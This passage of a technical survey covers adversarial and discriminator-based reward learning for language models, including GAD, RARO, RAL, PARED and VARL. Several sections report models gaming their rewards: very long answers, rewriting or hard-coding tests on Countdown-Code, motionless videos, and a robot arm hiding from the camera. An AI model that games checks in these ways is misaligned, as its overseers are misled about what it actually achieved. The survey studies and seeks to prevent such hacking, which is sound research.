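In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2025) applied this game to distillation, which means training a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Companies usually sell access to their best models as text only, so the student's developers can't see the probabilities that the teacher gives to each word. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), needs only the teacher's text.

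The student is the generator. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with a scoring head, an extra layer that turns the network's internal state after the last token into one unbounded score $s(x, y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Its loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with the teacher's answer always preferred:

$$L_D = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(s(x, y_{\text{teacher}}) - s(x, y_{\text{student}})\big)\right]$$

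Training goes as follows.

1. For one pass through the data, fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers. Over the same pass, train the discriminator to score the teacher's answers above the student's. This is the joint warm-up.
2. Take a batch of prompts and have the student write eight answers to each.
3. Score the answers with the discriminator and update the student by GRPO, with a very small KL penalty.
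4. Pair each of the eight answers with the teacher's answer to the same prompt and update the discriminator on the loss above.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for two more passes through the data.

The score has a simple meaning if the discriminator is ideal. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the teacher gives answer $y$ and $q(y)$ the probability that the student does. If one of two answers $a$ and $b$ is the teacher's, the probability that it is $a$ is

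$$\frac{p(a)\,q(b)}{p(a)\,q(b) + q(a)\,p(b)} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)} - \log\frac{p(b)}{q(b)}\right)$$

The best score is therefore $\log(p/q)$, plus a constant that can differ between prompts. GRPO subtracts the average score for each prompt, so the constant drops out. GAD's reward is thus the log density ratio, which AIRL also uses for robots. This reward depends on the student as well as the teacher, and *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines which student answers the discriminator should train on.

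An agent that follows this reward reduces $D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$, which hardly penalises it for omitting things the teacher writes. Sun and van der Schaar showed that fine-tuning reduces $D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$. That penalises omissions heavily, so a student too small to copy everything spreads its probability widely. Ye and colleagues illustrated this with a teacher distribution with several peaks and a student that could form only one. The fine-tuned student spread itself across all the peaks, while the GAD student concentrated where it could match the teacher.

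### How well the students did

Ye and colleagues collected 200,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat to prompts from real chatbot conversations. They trained five open models and had GPT-4o score the results against its own reference answers. A score near 50 presumably means about as good as GPT-4o's answer. GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7.

| Student | Before | Fine-tuning | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
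| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

The largest student scored 52.1, slightly above its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, but this doesn't show that it had become as good as the teacher. It was only 1.7 points behind before training, so the scale hardly separates the two models. Ye and colleagues also reported the checkpoint that GPT-4o scored highest, among those whose answers weren't too long. The student's answers averaged 439 tokens, against 329 for the teacher's, which may have raised its score because language models used as judges often favour longer answers.

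GAD's advantage over fine-tuning is better supported, since it appears for all five students. It also holds on three other sets of prompts. On these, fine-tuning barely changed the 14-billion-parameter student's score or lowered it, while GAD raised it by 1.3 to 1.7 points. Fine-tuned students shared more short word sequences with GPT-5-Chat than GAD students did but scored lower, so they seem to have copied its wording more than its quality.

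People compared answers from three of the students with answers from the original and fine-tuned models. In almost all of these comparisons, GAD won more than 50% of the time and lost less than 30%. The human comparisons didn't include GPT-5-Chat.

The "expert" in GAD is another language model, GPT-5-Chat. The discriminator is trained without human judgements, and its training labels record only which model wrote an answer, not whether the answer is true or helpful. If GPT-5-Chat has a habit that people dislike, the student is still rewarded for copying it. GAD therefore provides evidence about imitation, and about human preferences only indirectly, to the extent that GPT-5-Chat learned what people like during its own training.

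### What GAD depends on

Most of the gain over fine-tuning alone depended on warming up both the student and the discriminator. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 with the full warm-up, compared with 49.2 from fine-tuning alone. Without the student's part of the warm-up, it scored 49.7, and Ye and colleagues think this was because the discriminator could reject the early answers too easily. Without the discriminator's part, the score was 49.0. In that case, an untrained discriminator had to judge a student that already wrote somewhat like GPT-5-Chat, and its feedback was too poor to help.

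Comparing answers in the discriminator's loss also helped. When the discriminator instead classified each answer separately with cross-entropy, as in the original GAN, the 3-billion-parameter student scored 47.9 instead of 48.9. Using a larger discriminator lowered the scores. A 7-billion-parameter discriminator reduced the same student's score from 48.9 to 47.8, and doubling the discriminator's size for the 7-billion-parameter student reduced its score from 50.8 to 50.5.

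To test the effect of retraining the discriminator, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a student for one pass, trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes, then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was hacking the reward with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, roughly four times the teacher's average length. When they retrained the discriminator instead, they saw no sign of reward hacking over a full run.

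Even with retraining, though, the 14-billion-parameter student ended up writing a third more than its teacher, GPT-5-Chat. Ye and colleagues suggest that GAD students keep their original response length, but this student's responses had averaged 322 tokens before training.

In *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reran GAD on four students with 1 to 3 billion parameters, using one adversarial pass instead of two and a different model as the judge. On the chatbot prompts, GAD beat fine-tuning by 0.5 to 1.4 points for three of the students. The smallest scored 42.6 with GAD and 43.0 with fine-tuning. The method therefore seems to work, but its advantage is modest for small students.

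Cui and colleagues attribute part of the weakness to a mismatch between the two losses. GRPO learns from differences in score among the student's own answers to a prompt, but the discriminator's loss trains it only to score those answers below the teacher's. Suppose the teacher's answer scores 2. The average loss is 0.13 if two student answers both score 0, and 0.18 if they score −1 and 1. For a given average score, the loss is lowest when all the student's answers score the same, so it favours separating two of them only where the difference also helps the discriminator recognise the teacher.

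In GAD training, the scores in about 8.5% of the groups of answers had a spread less than 15% of the overall spread. GRPO divides by the spread within each group, so small scoring errors in these groups turn into full-sized updates. Cui and colleagues added a term to the discriminator's loss that keeps the scores in each group apart, then stretched the larger differences before updating the student. This raised the smallest student to 44.7 and a 3-billion-parameter one from 48.4 to 50.2. *SODA* (2026) goes further and drops the adversarial loop.

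### Models that see

PRISM, introduced in *Beyond SFT-to-RL* (Wang, Huang et al., 2026), is the most thorough extension to multimodal models. It adds a GAD-style stage between fine-tuning on about 1.37 million demonstrations and reinforcement learning with a verifier. The policy describes the image and then reasons about it. Because errors in the two parts need different corrections, the discriminator scores the description and the reasoning separately, and the reward is a weighted average of the two scores.

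The adversarial stage added almost nothing by itself, but it made later training with the verifier more effective. A 4-billion-parameter model started with an average accuracy of 59.7% on seven benchmarks, fell to 56.8% after fine-tuning, and reached 57.2% after the adversarial stage. Training with the verifier then raised its accuracy to 66.2%, compared with 61.8% for a model that skipped the adversarial stage and trained longer with the verifier to compensate. In the same comparison, an 8-billion-parameter model gained 6.0 points from the adversarial stage. Copying the demonstrator's way of describing and reasoning presumably gave the verifier better attempts to choose from.

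Without the initial fine-tuning, the discriminator could distinguish the policy's outputs from the demonstrations too easily, and final accuracy fell to 49.4%. Accuracy was 62.3% when the discriminator received the text but not the image. That discriminator couldn't distinguish invented descriptions from accurate ones, so the policy learned to sound like the demonstrations without describing what was in the image.

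Related work has applied the method to video and robots. *Beyond Single-Sample* (2026) uses a GAD-style score as one part of the reward for a model that answers questions about videos. *TAD* trains one robot policy to imitate another and has no separate warm-up for the discriminator.

### RARO: a critic that reasons

GAD's discriminator produces a score in one pass. That may be enough to recognise a chatbot's style, but a wrong answer to a mathematics problem can look like a right one. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduced RARO, a method in which the discriminator, called a critic, works through the problem in writing before it gives a verdict.

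The training data contain questions and expert answers, but not the experts' reasoning. Ordinary maximum likelihood is therefore impractical for a model that reasons before answering, because the probability of an answer is a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it. Training with a critic avoids this sum because the critic evaluates only the final answer.

In each round, the policy reasons and answers a question. The critic then sees the expert's answer and the policy's answer side by side and either picks the expert's or declares a tie. In the mathematics experiments the rewards were:

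| Critic's verdict | Reward for the critic | Reward for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

The critic does best to call a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure. Without that option, it would have to guess between two equally good answers, which would make the policy's reward random. A tie instead gives the policy a fixed reward of 0.6. This seems particularly useful in mathematics, where a correct answer matches the expert's and should be judged a tie. A wrong answer then receives a higher reward on average than a correct one only if it fools the critic more than 60% of the time.

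The policy and the critic are one language model with two different prompts, and a single GRPO update trains both. Half of the critic's training data comes from a replay buffer of the policy's past answers, so that tricks that once fooled the critic don't start working again.

Cai and colleagues removed these features one at a time with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath, a large set of mathematics problems. The full method solved 41.3% of the test problems, and plain fine-tuning solved 35.7%. Without the replay buffer, RARO's accuracy fell to 35.4%, as the policy cycled through a set of tricks until the critic called everything a tie. Without written reasoning, the critic also ended up always calling a tie, and accuracy was 35.9%. Accuracy was 36.9% when the critic judged answers one at a time, 38.6% without the tie option, and 39.4% with separate models. The replay buffer and the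 critic's reasoning therefore account for most of the advantage over fine-tuning, though each figure has a standard error of about 2 points.

### RARO against training with a verifier

Cai and colleagues compared RARO with reinforcement learning from a verifier, which they treat as an upper bound, and with several methods that use only the demonstrations. In Countdown, the model must combine four given numbers to make 24. For poetry, the table shows how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to a published poem on the same theme.

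| Task and model size | Before | Best other method without a verifier | RARO | With a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.4% | 43.1% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

On Countdown, RARO achieved 94% of the improvement achieved with the verifier. On DeepMath, it achieved between 55% and 60% at every size. One would expect this difference from a critic that has to check answers itself, because checking a Countdown answer takes only a little arithmetic, while checking a DeepMath answer may require solving the problem.

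The Countdown model also learned to search. It tries a combination, notes that the result is too high or too low, and tries another. Its accuracy rose from 33.1% with 256 tokens of reasoning to 61.3% with 4,096, while the fine-tuned model stayed at 40.7% regardless of the token limit. None of the expert answers showed searching, so the reward for the final answer alone must have encouraged it.

One competing method rewards reasoning that makes the expert's answer more probable, without using a discriminator. This is close to what the Arbital page on human-imitators calls retrodiction. The method came second on DeepMath but reached only 2.2% on Countdown. Cai and colleagues suspect that the original model was too weak on this task for its probabilities to be informative. Countdown puzzles can also have several solutions, and the method gives no direct credit for finding one other than the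 expert's.

RARO's critic remained useful after training. When it judged a knock-out tournament among 16 answers to each problem, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath rose to 68.4%. The critic could still help because the policy made plenty of mistakes for it to detect, unlike an ideal GAN generator, whose final samples the discriminator can't distinguish from real data.

Each RARO step took 15% to 32% longer than a step with a verifier, and RARO needed more steps. The rewards also oscillated on poetry, although the poems improved overall. Of the three tasks, poetry is the most relevant to human preferences, because people wrote the demonstrations, whereas GPT-5 supplied the Countdown answers. But GPT-5 judged the poems, so it is not clear that human readers would agree that they improved.

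### A judge larger than the model it trains

GAD worked best with a discriminator the size of the student, and RARO with a single shared model. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) found that a much larger discriminator can do better. In its method, RAL, a separate language model judges one answer at a time, without writing out any reasoning or seeing the generator's. The reward is the judge's probability that the answer is a reference answer. RAL uses this reward alone, whereas *Right in the Right Way* (2026) multiplies a similar reward by a verifier's result.

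Bou and colleagues tested it on three tasks that have verifiers, which they used only to measure the results.

| Task | Fine-tuning | RAL, smaller judge | RAL, larger judge | With a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.5% | 86.1% (0.6 billion) | 94.9% (4 billion) | 93.8% |
| Countdown, as a coding task | 44.9% | 71.8% (1.7 billion) | 87.8% (32 billion) | 85.8% |
| Chemical formula from a molecule's structure | 94.5% | 77.3% (8 billion) | 81.6% (32 billion) | 67.9% |

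With a large enough judge, RAL matched the verifier on the first two tasks and beat it on the third. Bou and colleagues trained RAL for longer than the verifier runs, which somewhat favors RAL in the comparison. On the chemistry task, plain fine-tuning beat every other method. Even so, RAL did not trail the verifier on these narrower tasks, as RARO clearly had on mathematics.

If all the answers to a prompt are wrong, a verifier gives each of them 0 and GRPO gets no training signal. Even then, the judge tended to score near misses above answers that were far off, so the generator could improve before it produced a correct answer.

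It isn't clear why a larger discriminator helped in RAL but not in GAD. The tasks and losses differ, but RAL also skips the discriminator's update when its recent accuracy is too high. GAD doesn't, so a larger discriminator may have become too accurate to guide the student.

Bou and colleagues then applied RAL to a task without a verifier, writing the abstract of a grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health from its title alone. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a 235-billion-parameter judge. People who had a biomedical PhD or were studying for one saw a real abstract and a generated one and tried to identify the generated one. They were wrong 55% of the time for the RAL-trained model, 44% for the same model before training and 37% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of three commercial models. Five language models were wrong less often, 35% of the time for the RAL-trained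 model and at most 4% for the others.

As training went on, the abstracts made more coherent arguments. They put forward hypotheses, based them on preliminary findings and proposed experiments to test them, as real applications do. But the model was given only the title, so it made up the findings.

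## Tests of whether a retrained discriminator prevents reward hacking

In the GAD experiments, researchers saw reward hacking only when they froze the discriminator. That comparison covered a single hack, and a discriminator made from a large network doesn't show which property of an answer it scores too highly. Later experiments used tasks with a known way to cheat and a reward whose weights people can read.

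### A reward with eight features

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, describe each answer by just eight numbers. Two are scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from a fixed language model, five are the shares of different topics in the answer's vocabulary, and the last is its length. Their method, PARED, trains a logistic discriminator on these features:

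$$D = \sigma\big(w \cdot P(z) + b\big)$$

Here $z$ is the list of eight features, $P(z)$ extends this list with their squares and pairwise products, and $w$ gives each term a weight. The policy's reward is $\log D$.

Wiliński and colleagues used 4,000 answers by GPT-5.1 as demonstrations, half written for adults and half for children, and fitted a separate discriminator for each audience. The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model already fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. They trained it for 1,250 steps with a KL penalty. In one run they froze the discriminator after its first fit. In the other they refitted it on every new batch, giving half the weight to the original data and half to answers from the last 30 steps and their matching demonstrations.

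| Discriminator | Mean length, first 50 steps | Mean length, last 50 steps | AUC near the end | Win rate against the original Qwen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 574 tokens | 1,480 tokens | 0.076 | 58.1% |
| Refitted | 553 tokens | 648 tokens | 0.54 | 85.8% |

The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen expert answer scores higher than a randomly chosen policy answer. An AUC of 1 means that every expert answer scores above every policy answer, and random scores would give 0.5. At an AUC of 0.076, the policy's answer outscored the expert's about 92% of the time. A policy that imitated the experts perfectly would have brought the AUC to 0.5, so a value far below that is a useful warning of reward hacking.

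The discriminator's weights show how the hack worked. For adult answers, length (in units of 2,048 tokens) had a weight of +2.57, and its square had a weight of +2.75. Ignoring the products of length with other features, going from 574 to 1,480 tokens therefore adds about 2.4 to the discriminator's unbounded score, which multiplies the odds $D/(1-D)$ by more than ten. The demonstrations averaged only 532 tokens, so a good imitator would have shortened its answers slightly.

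The discriminator probably favoured long answers because the fine-tuned policy already resembled the demonstrations closely. Its AUC was only about 0.52 at the start, so its weights probably reflected small accidental differences, which training then magnified. When Wiliński and colleagues started from the original Qwen model instead, the first discriminator had much more to learn from (an AUC of 0.83), and freezing it didn't cause the same growth in length. In a direct comparison from that start, the refitted version won 53.4% of the time, which is too close to 50% to show a difference.

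The reward hacking also made the answers worse. Before any reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model won 79.0% of its comparisons against the original Qwen model, so training on the frozen reward undid most of the gain from fine-tuning. The policy trained with refitting beat the one trained without it in 84.2% of direct comparisons. All these win rates exclude ties and come from one language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged each pair twice, once in each order.

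Wiliński and colleagues then removed length from the features and repeated both runs. The win rate was 83.7% with a frozen discriminator and 84.6% with a refitted one. Almost all the benefit of refitting in this experiment therefore came from blocking one hack, and removing one feature worked about as well. Unlike refitting, though, removing a feature requires designers to know which one the policy will exploit.

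The policy can still differ from the experts, even on the eight features, when the AUC is near 0.5, because this discriminator settles on 0.5 everywhere once the averages of the features, their squares and their products match. During the refitted run, a more general measure of the distance between the two sets of features rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236, and mean length ended 22% above that of the demonstrations.

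Two of the features are already quality scores, which the policy could maximise directly. When Wiliński and colleagues tried this, starting from the fine-tuned model, the win rate fell from 79.0% to 73.8%. For a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, however, maximising the scores gave a higher win rate than PARED (75.9% against 61.8%). Whether it helps to learn from demonstrations how to combine the features therefore depends on the model.

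### Why VARL multiplies

PARED has no check of whether an answer is correct. *Right in the Right Way* combines a discriminator with a verifier, in a method called VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning). The reward is

$$R = v \cdot D$$

where $v$ is 1 if the answer passes the verifier and 0 if it fails, and $D$ is the discriminator's probability that the answer is a demonstration.

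Suppose that a model can either attempt a problem honestly, which succeeds 20% of the time, or tamper with the test, which always succeeds. Suppose also that the discriminator gives honest answers 0.5 and recognises tampering well enough to give it 0.05. The average rewards are then:

| Reward | Honest attempt | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| $v \cdot D$ | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 |
| $v + D$ | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.70 | 1 + 0.05 = 1.05 |

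Adding the two scores still gives tampering the full point from the verifier, and the discriminator can lower the total by at most one point. If the scores are multiplied instead, an answer needs both a pass from the verifier and a reasonable score from the discriminator. An answer that looks human but fails the tests earns nothing, so the model can't trade correctness for style. Multiplication also removes the need to choose a weight for each score.

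VARL multiplies the verifier's result by the probability $D$ rather than by AIRL's reward, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which is negative whenever $D$ is below 0.5. With AIRL's reward, a correct answer in an unusual style would earn less than a wrong one, which earns 0. $D$ avoids this because it stays between 0 and 1, which also keeps the policy updates from becoming too noisy.

VARL trains the discriminator only on answers that pass the verifier, because failed answers get no reward whatever their style. If it also trained on failed answers, the discriminator could distinguish the policy's answers from the demonstrator's by their mistakes, which the verifier already catches.

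### Cheating on Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of the Countdown puzzle that allows this kind of tampering. The model receives and must return two files, one with the numbers and a blank for the solution, and one with the test that checks the solution. It can fill in the blank honestly, but it can also rewrite the test so that it always passes, or change the target to a number it can reach. Training rewards any answer that passes the returned test. Researchers separately check each solution against the original puzzle, so they can count exactly how often the model cheats.

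Khalifa and colleagues found that a few bad examples are enough to start the cheating. They fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 1.2% cheated, and then trained them on the flawed reward. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model then cheated on 96% of problems. On ordinary programming tasks, the share of its solutions passing the visible tests that did so by cheating, such as by hard-coding the expected outputs, also rose from 3% to 38%.

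The VARL experiment used a worse starting point, since 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating. The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on them, then trained it on the flawed reward with KL coefficients of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. The hacking rate stayed above 96% with all three. With VARL, the rate was 1%, and the share of puzzles the model really solved rose from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as when the reward came from the original test.

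The KL penalty fails here because cheating requires little change to the policy. If the fine-tuned model cheats in 1% of its answers, a policy that always cheats in the same ways has a KL divergence from it of $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. Even with the largest coefficient, 0.01, the penalty is only 0.046, while passing the test earns a reward of 1. A much larger coefficient might stop the cheating, but it would also restrict honest improvement.

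Under VARL, the hacking rate rose around step 30 and soon fell back to nearly zero. The developers hypothesize that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign that an output came from the model, which lowered the reward for cheating and pushed the policy back towards solving puzzles.

The formula for the ideal discriminator supports this. If cheats make up 10% of the demonstrations and a share $q$ of the policy's passing answers, the discriminator outputs $0.1/(0.1+q)$ for a typical cheat. That is 0.5 when $q$ is 10%, 0.17 when it is 50%, and 0.09 when it is 96%. An honest solution that passes would get 0.96 when $q$ is 96%, about ten times as much as a cheat.

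Given the same formula, the final rate of 1% is surprisingly low. Once cheats are only as common as in the demonstrations, an ideal discriminator scores them 0.5, the same as honest solutions. Cheating would then earn more reward on average, because it always passes and honest attempts sometimes fail, so cheats should settle somewhere above 10% of passing answers. VARL's replay buffer may explain the lower rate. Half of the generated answers used to train the discriminator are a random sample of all passing answers so far, so cheats from around step 30 can stay in its training data long after the policy stops producing them. No experiment has tested this explanation, and it would be unwise to rely on a discriminator always removing a habit found in a tenth of the demonstrations.

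This task has simpler remedies. Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning their 7-billion-parameter model, and hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy they tried. A penalty for editing the files also kept hacking below 20%. Both remedies require someone to know what the cheat looks like, whereas VARL doesn't require this knowledge. Filtering also wouldn't help if a model discovers the cheat by itself. In the same study, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model did so without seeing any cheating examples, and reached a hacking rate of about 60%.

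### Bug fixes and stories

VARL's other experiments used human demonstrations. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to repair Python programs from 22,000 buggy contest submissions and their human fixes. The prompt asked the model to correct the code without rewriting everything. When trained on unit tests alone, the model became more accurate but learned to rewrite whole programs anyway. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same level as unit tests alone, with edits about as small as people's.

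Rewriting all the code to pass the tests is a problem similar to tampering with the tests, though it isn't cheating in the same sense. The programmer wanted a small change, and the unit tests don't measure how much the code changed. When the researchers trained with the discriminator alone, the model made small edits but didn't become more accurate. The discriminator apparently learned to recognise a human edit much more easily than a correct one.

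Adding the two rewards worked about as well as multiplying them on this task, but much worse on Countdown-Code. On this task, a smaller edit always looks somewhat more human, so the discriminator's score alone guides the policy towards better style. On Countdown-Code, the policy can easily get the verifier's full point, and adding the rewards lets it keep that point whatever the discriminator's score.

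Stories have no real verifier, so a language model compared each of the policy's stories with a human one on the same prompt, and the policy earned a point if its story won. The demonstrations were popular stories from Reddit. VARL raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, as judged by GPT-5.5, a different and stronger model than the training judge. Training on the training judge's verdict alone gave a slightly higher win rate but made the stories much more alike. More than half had an ominous tone, against 10% of the human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, which was rare with every other method. A stronger KL penalty kept the stories somewhat closer to human ones, but it reduced the gain in win rate, and the stories were still less like human writing than VARL's.

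The story experiment also shows that the results depend heavily on the discriminator's input. VARL's discriminator normally receives another language model's short summary of each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality. When it received the full text instead, it relied heavily on length. The length of the policy's stories then swung widely during training, and they won less often with the training judge. Presumably the discriminator associated long stories with the policy until the policy wrote short ones, and then associated short stories with it, much as the discriminator's slope oscillates in the Dirac-GAN.

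PARED's refitted discriminator also had length as a feature, yet the length of its policy's answers stayed steady. PARED keeps half of the discriminator's training weight on the original data, which may have reduced such swings, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### Playing with musicians

Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) studied a form of reward hacking that makes a musical partner boring in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*. Their policy plays chords under a melody as someone performs it, without knowing which notes come next. A model that only imitates written music does this badly, because that music contains few wrong guesses and recoveries to learn from.

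Reinforcement learning gives the model that practice. The main reward is for coherence, and comes from frozen networks trained to recognise which chords belong with which melody. The policy can exploit it by repeating a few simple chords that go with almost anything. To prevent this, Wu and colleagues added a discriminator that receives only the chords and learns to tell the policy's sequences from those in the data. The total reward is

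$$R = R_{\text{coherence}} + R_{\text{rules}} - \log(1 - D)$$

where $R_{\text{rules}}$ contains penalties for long silences, stopping early, invalid output and playing the same chord more than four times in a row.

For the first 200 policy updates, the discriminator is updated once every five policy updates. After that, it is updated only if the adversarial reward, $-\log(1-D)$, has averaged more than 1.0 over the last three policy updates. That threshold corresponds to a $D$ of about 0.63, so the discriminator is updated only when the policy is fooling it fairly well. Over 1,000 policy updates, the discriminator was updated 67 times, including 40 times during the first 200.

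Wu and colleagues measured harmony as the share of time the melody note belonged to the chord, and diversity with a score that approximates the number of distinct chord patterns. They tested the models on melodies held out from the training collections and on a separate collection of songs.

| Model | Harmony, held-out melodies | Diversity, held-out melodies | Harmony, new collection | Diversity, new collection |
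|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, no discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Original human chords | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator restored diversity to roughly the level of human music without any loss of harmony. The gains in diversity and harmony both held up across training runs with three random seeds, but on the held-out melodies the average gain in harmony (0.020) was only slightly larger than the standard deviation between the adversarial runs (0.017). Replacing PPO with a variant of GRPO gave similar results, with diversity rising from 16.9 to 26.6 on the held-out melodies.

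Twelve experienced musicians then played with three systems without knowing which was which. They gave the adversarially trained model the highest average ratings for matching their melody, adapting quickly and leaving them in control. Its ratings for quick adaptation and control were significantly higher than those for ReaLchords, an earlier system trained by reinforcement learning without a discriminator. One musician complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords". This is the only one of these experiments in which people used the trained model, but it doesn't isolate the discriminator's effect. ReaLchords was also trained on less varied data and without a bonus for random choices, and the musicians didn't try a version of the new model with only the discriminator removed.

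The discriminator alone did not prevent reward hacking. When Wu and colleagues removed the rule penalties but kept the discriminator, the policy learned to produce sequences that weren't valid chords. Restoring only the penalty for invalid output fixed this. Doubling the weight on the adversarial reward didn't help, and lowered harmony on the held-out melodies from 0.497 to 0.456, as the policy responded less to the melody.

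Giving the discriminator the melody as well as the chords also made the results worse. Diversity on the held-out melodies fell from 26.6 to 23.5, perhaps because the training set was small enough for the discriminator to memorise particular melody-chord pairs.

### Which hacks retraining can remove

These experiments suggest that retraining the discriminator suppresses a hack if the hack is rare or absent in the demonstrations and can be detected from the discriminator's input. The first condition follows from the formula $D^* = p/(p+q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are now how common the hack is in the demonstrations and in the policy's output. As the policy uses the hack more, $q$ grows and the reward for the hack falls, though not very far if $p$ is large.

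Very long answers and rewritten tests meet both conditions. An invented citation might not, because none of PARED's eight features would directly record it, although the helpfulness score might drop if the scoring model detected the invention. VARL's discriminator for Countdown-Code receives the two finished files but not the model's reasoning, so it could hardly penalise a model for planning a cheat that it never carried out.

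A discriminator that meets the two conditions can suppress a hack, but the size and timing of its reward also matter. The policy kept producing invalid chord sequences even though none appear in human music and the discriminator received every chord. The other rewards may have outweighed the discriminator's, since Wu and colleagues add them together, or the discriminator may have updated too rarely to respond.

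PARED provides the most direct evidence about retraining because its two runs differ only in whether the discriminator was retrained. The VARL and music experiments compare a retrained discriminator with no discriminator, so they can't show how well a frozen one would have worked. But the fall in cheating after step 30 suggests that retraining was important for VARL.

All the language models trained in these tests had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest models of 2026, and a more capable policy may find hacks that these discriminators would miss. GPT-5.1 and o4-mini wrote the demonstrations for PARED and Countdown-Code, so matching those demonstrations isn't the same as matching human ones. Language models also judged PARED's answers and VARL's stories, and they could make the same mistakes as the policy about what makes an answer good. The Countdown-Code and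 bug-fixing results are more reliable on this point because programs checked them.

Researchers can also look for unpredicted hacks during training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) have a language model read the policy's answers from time to time and write penalties for bad habits that the reward predictor seems to reward. A second model applies the penalties to every answer. On clinical counselling and creative writing, the method allowed longer training and gave better results on outside benchmarks than the reward predictor alone. The gains persisted even after they retrained the predictor on those habits, so written penalties and retraining don't seem interchangeable.

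### A retrained reward that still failed

Retraining can also replace one hack with another. In *CoRe*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters against a reward predictor. The predictor's gradient passes directly into the generator, as in an image GAN, so the generator learns to exploit the predictor quickly. With a frozen predictor and nothing to hold the generator near real videos, the output began to blur after about 15 updates and collapsed by update 100. An additional loss on real videos slowed this decline. Over 1,000 updates, the reward still rose from 0.64 to 0.74, while a score for the amount of motion fell from 68 to 28.

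Su and colleagues then retrained the predictor on the generator's latest videos, together with pairs of real videos labelled as better and worse. The motion score at first improved to 90 but had dropped to 19 by step 750. The generator had learned to make almost motionless videos, which do well on measures of frame-to-frame consistency.

Su and colleagues traced the problem to the generator's target score. The loss pushed the generator toward a score of 0.9, but the retrained predictor gave both real and generated videos about 0.55. The generator therefore kept changing even when its videos already scored as well as real ones. They replaced the fixed target with the score of a real video for the same prompt, so the loss stops pushing once the generated video scores at least as high. The loss stopped pushing on 44% of the generator's updates. In runs from the same starting point, the motion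 score was 69 with the new target and 57 with the old one.

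## Instability when the agent and its reward are trained together

An agent trained against a discriminator can have the same problems as an image generator, including circling and mode collapse, as well as some of its own. The agent gets a single number for each action or answer, so it learns nothing if the discriminator gives everything the same low score. Many agents also have to predict their future rewards, and those predictions go out of date whenever the discriminator changes. Researchers have found remedies for most of these problems, but a remedy that is essential for one kind of agent can be useless or harmful for another.

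### When the discriminator learns the wrong difference

A discriminator can lower its loss by using any difference between the demonstrations and the agent's behaviour, including differences irrelevant to the task. Suppose the demonstrations show a robot arm lifting a block in slightly brighter light than in the agent's frames. Early on, the discriminator can distinguish the two because the agent keeps failing. Once the agent succeeds, the lighting is the most useful remaining difference. The discriminator may then give every frame from the agent a low score, whether or not the arm is holding the block.

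In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) discuss both this failure and its opposite, in which a reward predictor gives high scores to behaviour unlike anything in its training data. In one of their experiments, a simulated arm dropped the object it was supposed to lift and moved its gripper out of the camera's view, and the predictor still gave this a high score. In another, the arm blocked the camera's view of the cubes it was supposed to stack.

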